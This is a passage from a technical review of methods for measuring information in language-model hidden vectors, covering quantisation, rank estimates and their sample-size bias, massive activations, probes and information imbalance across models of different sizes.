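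For language models, 8 bits per number is almost always enough. In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B averaged 78.9% on four benchmarks at 16 bits, 78.7% with 8-bit integers, and between 74.0% and 75.6% with several 4-bit methods. These tests also rounded the weights, so rounding the hidden numbers caused only part of the loss. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) describes over 500,000 evaluations by Kurtic and colleagues, in which 8-bit floating-point weights and hidden numbers caused no measurable loss in Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

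At 4 bits, the size of the loss depends on the test. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the inputs to each layer's weight matrices but not the weights. With the best settings for four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on factual questions answered without a source text fell by 10% to 23%.

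Rounding did the most damage to rare facts. In three of the models, it removed 43% to 51% of the correct answers that none of the other models gave, but only 6% to 9% of those that all the others gave. Ordinary text seldom depends on rare facts, so losing them barely changes perplexity.

Even perplexity and squared error together don't determine how many facts a model can still recall. In Llama-3.2-3B, Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error with random noise that had the same squared error. Perplexity was nearly the same (8.94 with noise, 8.84 with rounding), but the model lost 506 of its 777 correct answers with noise and 227 with rounding. The noise spread the error differently across the coordinates, and some coordinates evidently matter more than others for recalling facts.

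A similar test reduces the precision of the key-value cache, which stores the numbers that attention reads from each earlier token. Qwen3-8B stores 2,048 of these numbers per token at each layer, half the width of its hidden vector. *RateQuant* (Zuo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much perplexity rises when the cache uses fewer bits per number. In the last column, the attention heads where errors raise the loss most get more bits, while the average stays at 2.5 bits per number.

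| Model | 4 bits | 2.5 bits | 2.5 bits, unevenly assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0% | 18.5% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.0% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 28.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.3% | 9.9% | 5.6% |

The largest model lost the least, but both 8-billion-parameter models lost more than the smaller models in their families, so the loss did not fall steadily with size. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026), a standard transformer with 730 million parameters lost more accuracy from rounding than one with 194 million. Zuo and colleagues found that assigning the bits well at 2.5 bits roughly halved the damage in every model they tested, an effect about as large as most of the differences between models.

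The rounding error itself varies less between models. *RDKV* (2026) reports that rounding the cached values to 4 bits gave a relative squared error of 1.2% to 1.4% in three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Differences in perplexity may therefore depend more on how sensitive a model is to errors than on how accurately 4 bits can represent its numbers.

For the cache too, the measured harm depends on the test. Zandieh and colleagues found only slight harm at 2.5 bits on long-text tasks, such as finding one planted sentence. Zuo and colleagues used the same rounding method for the table above, where perplexity rose by 10% to 29% at 2.5 bits.

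### Manifold capacity

All these tests depend on a particular task. Manifold capacity instead averages over many artificial tasks. Its inventors, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, treat all the vectors that a layer produces for one category, such as photographs of one dog breed, as a single cloud of points, or manifold. The measurement works like this:

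1. Take the clouds of $P$ categories.
2. Give each category a random label, + or −, which applies to its whole cloud.
3. Project the vectors onto $n$ random directions and check whether a flat boundary can separate the two labels.
4. Repeat with new labels and directions, and lower $n$ until the separation succeeds half the time.
5. Divide $P$ by this value of $n$.

The result is the number of separable categories per dimension. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) describes a shortcut that estimates this number with a formula from statistical physics.

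If every category is a single point, an exact answer is possible. For points in general position and a boundary through the origin, the share of labellings that can be separated is

$$\frac{1}{2^{P-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

For 100 categories, this is about 2% with 40 dimensions, 50% with 50 and 98% with 60. The capacity is 100/50, or 2.

If the photographs in each category vary in one direction that other categories don't share, each category is a long line instead of a point. The boundary must run parallel to all 100 lines, or some line will cross it. This uses up 100 dimensions, and separating the categories as points takes another 50, so the separation needs 150 dimensions and the capacity falls to 0.67. If each category varies in five directions of its own, the separation needs 550 dimensions and the capacity is 0.18. But if all the categories vary in the same direction,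 such as brightness, the boundary has to run parallel to only that direction, so the separation needs 51 dimensions and the capacity is 1.96.

Real clouds have limited extent, so they reduce capacity less than infinite lines do. The example still shows what measuring capacity adds to measuring rank. Variation within categories can raise a layer's soft rank while making the categories harder to separate, whereas capacity falls only in proportion to how much that variation interferes with separating them.

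Capacity is a promising measure for comparing small and large networks because the ratio doesn't include the layer's width. But a narrow layer needs a test with fewer categories. At a capacity of 0.05, separating 100 categories takes 2,000 dimensions, which is possible in a layer with 4,096 dimensions but not in one with 512.

Random labels remove the dependence on one task, but the researcher still chooses the categories. If a layer shrinks each of 100 dog breeds to a single point, its capacity for breeds can reach 2 even though it has lost everything else about the photographs, including whether the dog was indoors.

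## Comparing readings from small and very large models

Two layers that use their width equally well can still give different readings, because other differences between models can also affect the measurement. Larger models have wider vectors, and researchers often run fewer inputs through them. In some models, a few coordinates of the vectors are far larger than the rest, and different model families split text into tokens differently.

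### Too few samples

If a layer's vectors average to zero and have about the same length, its hard rank is one divided by the average squared cosine over all pairs of inputs. When the variance is equal in $D$ directions, the squared cosine between two different inputs averages $1/D$. But a sample of $N$ inputs also pairs each input with itself, at a cosine of 1, and these self-pairs make up $1/N$ of the total. The measured hard rank is therefore about

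$$\frac{1}{1/D + 1/N} = \frac{D}{1 + D/N}.$$

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general formula with a third term for recordings that miss some of the neurons, as brain recordings do. Researchers can read every coordinate of an artificial network's hidden vectors, so only the number of inputs matters there.

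With 2,000 inputs, a layer that spreads its variance evenly over 8,192 dimensions has a measured hard rank of about 1,600, or 20% of its width. For a layer that does the same over 512 dimensions, the measured rank is about 408, or 80%. A power law through these two points has an exponent of 0.5 instead of the true value of 1, so the wide layer would seem to leave most of its directions unused.

The bias depends on the true rank, not on the layer's width. If the true hard rank is 80, as it might be even in a very wide layer, 2,000 inputs give an estimate of 77. Large samples are necessary only when the rank is high, as in the Qwen3 and Llama compressors.

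Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out the self-pairs and similar overlaps created by subtracting the average. On artificial data with 50 true dimensions and added noise, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 across a wide range of sample sizes. They also tested it on a Llama 3 model with a width of 4,096, using the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The corrected estimate hardly changed when they used fewer sentences. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low but followed roughly the right pattern across layers. Small samples therefore distort comparisons between models more than comparisons between layers of one model.

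The correction assumes that the inputs are independent, but tokens from the same passage are related. It also applies only to hard rank. For soft rank, researchers can add inputs until the reading stops rising.

Small samples can also give the wrong directions. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) studied how to add noise to stored hidden vectors to keep anyone from recovering the text. This required finding the directions that most affect a model's predictions, which Bell did using loss gradients (how much the loss changes when each coordinate changes slightly). In three models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, 128 directions accounted for over 99% of the gradients' squared size across 200 pieces of text.

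Bell then took 400 new pieces of text for each model and split them in half. In each half, the best 128 directions again accounted for about 99%. But the best directions from the first half accounted for only 5% to 7% of the second half, compared with about 3% for 128 random directions. The 99% was therefore specific to the sample. The best 128 directions would account for 64% of 200 gradients even if the gradients were all perpendicular and equal in size.

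This also undermines the comparison between model sizes. For models with up to about 3 billion parameters, Bell used 2,000 pieces of text and found shares of 53% to 67%. For the larger models, whose gradients take more memory, the sample dropped to 200 and the share rose to 99%. Some of that increase could come from the models themselves, but we can't tell how much from this design. Bell measured covariances of gradients, but the same problem applies to covariances of hidden vectors. The remedy is to use the same number of inputs for every model, ideally many more than the width, and to check the directions on a second sample.

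### A few very large coordinates

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual definition of a massive activation: a value above 100 that is also at least 1,000 times the median. Massive activations occur in a few fixed coordinates and on particular tokens, often the marker that begins a text.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) measured their effect on Qwen3-0.6B, which has a width of 1,024. The last column uses the singular-value version of soft rank.

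| Layer | Vectors scaled to equal length? | Soft rank | Singular-value version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 28 | No | 1.06 | 121 |
| 14 of 28 | Yes | 309 | 782 |
| Last | No | 193 | 823 |
| Last | Yes | 192 | 818 |

Without scaling, one direction holds 99.5% of the variance in layer 14, and the layer seems to use almost none of its width. With scaling, layer 14's soft rank is higher than the last layer's. The singular-value version is still slightly higher for the last layer, so the two formulas give different answers about which layer uses more directions. Wang used about 31,000 token vectors, so a shortage of samples doesn't explain the difference.

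Massive activations also explain much of the dip in middle-layer entropy that Skean and colleagues interpreted as compression. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that if the first token's squared length is $c$ times that of all the other tokens combined, the strongest direction has at least $c/(c+1)$ of the total squared length. When they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the normalised entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The first token therefore caused most of the dip in this model, so the dip is weak evidence of how the model represents the rest of the text.

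Outliers can reverse a comparison by size. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in the hidden vectors of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two directions were enough to explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B the values reached only 30 to 40, and explaining that much variance took hundreds of directions. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's vector in Llama 3 8B was about 100 times as long as the others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* studies the vectors of individual words, so it may have left out the first token.

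Scaling all vectors to equal length solves the problem of one very long vector, but it doesn't solve the problem of a coordinate that is large in every vector. Two unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers, each +1 or −1, have a cosine near zero. Adding a coordinate of 200 to both raises the cosine to 0.91. Soft entropy compares vectors by their cosines without first subtracting the average vector, so it would treat these two as nearly identical. Subtracting the average would remove the shared 200. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would also shrink the outliers, but Wang avoids this because differences in variance are part of what rank should measure.

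### Tokens and bytes

A model that cuts text into longer tokens has more to predict in each one, so its loss per token tends to be higher. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the standard conversion, which divides by the length of the text in bytes (one byte per character in plain English):

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{loss per token in nats}}{\ln 2}.$$

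Suppose one model has a loss of 2.1 nats per token and averages 4.2 bytes per token, and another has a loss of 2.4 nats and averages 5 bytes. The second model has a higher loss per token but a lower loss per byte, at 0.69 bits compared with 0.72.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) argues that bits per byte depends on how many tokens the tokeniser produces per byte and how many bits the model uses for each token, although researchers often describe the measure as independent of the tokeniser. Bits per byte is a fair score for a tokeniser and a model together, but it can't show which of them caused a difference in scores.

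The conversion also doesn't help measures that use tokens as labels, such as the complexity and expressivity estimates of Conklin and colleagues. Those would need labels that don't depend on the tokeniser, such as whole words.

### Wider vectors and larger probes

A linear probe has one weight per coordinate, so widening the hidden vector from 512 to 8,192 coordinates gives the probe 16 times as many weights. With 2,000 examples and random yes/no labels, a probe on the wider vector can fit every label, while a probe on the narrower one almost never can.

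*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) points out that noise inflates the measured separation between two classes in proportion to width divided by sample size. Suppose two classes don't differ, every coordinate has variance 1, and there are 1,000 examples of each class. The class averages will still be about 1.0 apart at a width of 512 and 2.9 apart at a width of 4,096. If those distances were real, a probe could tell which of two examples belongs to which class 76% of the time at the smaller width and 98% at the larger, but the true figure is 50% at both. Cross-fitting removes the inflation by finding the direction between the classes on one part of the data and measuring the distance along it on another.

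Testing a probe on new examples avoids this inflation, but the score can then be too low if the probe had too few training examples. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe on the same model's vectors of 5,376 numbers scored 0.39 on a control task after training on about 218 artificial scenarios, 0.62 after 421 and 0.75 after 852. Someone with only the smallest dataset might have concluded that the vectors barely held the information.

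One common remedy is to train the same probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on random ones. Selectivity doesn't always agree with codelength, Voita and Titov's remedy. In ELMo, selectivity is higher for layer 2 (7.9 points) than for layer 1 (5.6 points), but the codelength for the real tags is shorter in layer 1.

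Another remedy is to shorten the vectors before training the probe. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) kept only the directions with the most variance and used validation to choose how many to keep. In Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters, this matched or beat using the full vector. Keeping the same number of directions in a small and a large model would give both probes the same number of weights, though it could discard low-variance directions that the task needs.

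### Information imbalance

Information imbalance avoids estimating bits or counting dimensions. It measures whether inputs that are close together in one representation are also close together in another. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, compute it like this:

1. Collect two representations, $X$ and $Y$, of the same $N$ items, such as sentences in English and their Italian translations.
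2. For each item, find its nearest neighbour in $X$.
3. Rank all the other items by their distance from it in $Y$, and record the rank of that neighbour.
4. Average these ranks and multiply by $2/(N-1)$.

The result is close to 0 if neighbours in $X$ are also neighbours in $Y$, and about 1 if neighbours in $X$ are no closer in $Y$ than randomly chosen items. With 1,001 items, an average rank of 100 gives 0.2.

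The imbalance from $X$ to $Y$ can differ from the imbalance from $Y$ to $X$. Suppose $X$ is a town's latitude and longitude and $Y$ is its latitude alone. Towns that are close in $X$ are always close in $Y$, but two towns at the same latitude can be on opposite sides of the world, so the imbalance from $Y$ to $X$ is much higher.

Acevedo and colleagues checked this on artificial data in which $Y$ was a noisy transformation of $X$. Information imbalance correctly showed that $X$ was more informative than $Y$, which symmetric scores such as CKA cannot do. Width also distorted CKA, which was close to 1 even when they compared a vector of 10,000 random numbers with only a small part of itself.

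The measure was then applied to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, using 1,000 to 3,000 pairs of sentences from novels, each an English sentence and its translation into Spanish, Italian, German, French, Dutch or Hungarian. Translations predicted each other's neighbours best in a broad band of central layers. This held for all six languages, though predictions were weaker for Hungarian. Shuffling the pairs raised the imbalance to 1 in every layer, so the result depended on the paired sentences having the same meaning.

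Averaging the vectors of the last 20 tokens gave much better predictions than using the last token alone. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that the meaning is spread over many tokens. That is plausible, but averaging also cancels out details specific to each token, such as its position. The last token might also hold much of the meaning, alongside other information that affects the distances more.

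English sentences predicted their translations better than the translations predicted the English, mainly in the last quarter of the network. The two directions were equal in the middle layers, where predictions were best, and the translations were slightly better predictors in the very first layers. Acevedo and colleagues link the English advantage to the larger amount of English in the training data.

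Predictions between translations also improved with model size, from Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3. When DeepSeek-V3 and the 8B model read the same English text, DeepSeek-V3's vectors predicted the 8B model's neighbours far better than the 8B model's vectors predicted DeepSeek-V3's in the second half of the network.

The imbalance compares which inputs are closest in two representations, whatever their widths. Repeating every number in a vector ten times would make it ten times as wide without changing which inputs are closest, so the imbalance would stay the same. These results therefore don't show that DeepSeek-V3 stores more bits per dimension. Because the imbalance depends on distances, a few very large coordinates can distort it too.

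### Several measures on the same models

Few studies apply several measures to the same models, and their results agree only partly. In DeepSeek-V3, CKA and a score based on shared neighbours gave roughly the same pattern across layers as information imbalance.

The rank formulas agreed much less after Wang deliberately damaged Qwen3-0.6B. Training it repeatedly on the same eight examples gave a loss on unseen text of 4.43 nats per token, compared with 2.53 for a healthy run. Soft rank nearly doubled, from 175 to 329, and the singular-value version also rose. A learning rate that was too high also damaged the model, but the singular-value version fell and soft rank showed no clear change. In a second set of runs with this learning rate, the singular-value version fell in all three runs when the average was subtracted, but rose in two of them when it was not. The choice of formula can therefore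 determine whether rank seems to rise or fall.

Comparing one small model with one large model can also make a difference between model families look like an effect of size. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely the distances between token vectors resemble distances along a branching tree. The final-layer score changed by −0.03 from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in one series of Qwen2.5 models and by +0.04 in another, but it ranged from 0.43 to 0.63 among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These scores should be read with caution. The published formula cannot give a value above 0.5 for any set of distances, yet the middle layers score about 0.995, so the code must compute something different.

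### Reach and requirements

The table lists the largest model that the named studies measured. Soft entropy needs no width correction beyond its calibrated temperature, but the other requirements vary greatly.

| Measure | Largest model | What it needs besides hidden vectors | Check against a known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned mutual information | MNIST classifiers (Goldfeld and colleagues) | Labels; enough samples to fill the bins | Yes; wrong unless the bins are very small |
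| Neural estimators of mutual information | Up to 1,536 units per layer (Inoue and colleagues) | Training a second network or layer; many samples | Yes; often too low when the true value is high |
| Soft entropy | At least 32 billion parameters (Conklin and colleagues) | About 10,000 passages; labels for mutual information | Gaussian data with up to 256 dimensions |
| Probes | 72 billion parameters (Wu and Wei) | Labels; training a probe | Random labels as a control |
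| Codelength | 410 million parameters (van der Wal and colleagues) | Labels; training a probe repeatedly | Random labels as a control |
| Soft and hard rank | 90 billion parameters (*When Less is More*); 120 billion, on one prompt (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues) | Many more samples than the true rank | Hard rank only, with 50 true dimensions (Chun and colleagues) |
| Intrinsic dimension | 8 billion parameters (*Local and Global Regimes*) | Enough samples to have close neighbours | Yes; TwoNN is too high with noisy data (Chun and colleagues) |
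| Effective features | 70 million parameters (Bereska and colleagues) | Training a sparse autoencoder | Toy models; the ranking was mostly right |
| Cramming | 8 billion parameters (Kuratov and colleagues) | Weights; thousands of optimisation steps per text | The text itself, but the result is only a lower limit |
| Shrinking tests | 405 billion parameters (Kurtic and colleagues) | A task with a score | Theoretical limits for squared error, not for task scores |
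| Information imbalance | 671 billion parameters (Acevedo and colleagues) | Paired inputs, 1,000 or more | Gaussian data; the direction was right |

Most published readings come from open-weight models, because outsiders need the weights to obtain the hidden vectors. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text, although some also sell text embeddings, which customers can shorten and test. OpenAI and Anthropic could train the dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet because they had access to their own models' hidden vectors. The largest model in the table, DeepSeek-V3, has only about a quarter as many parameters as Kimi K3.
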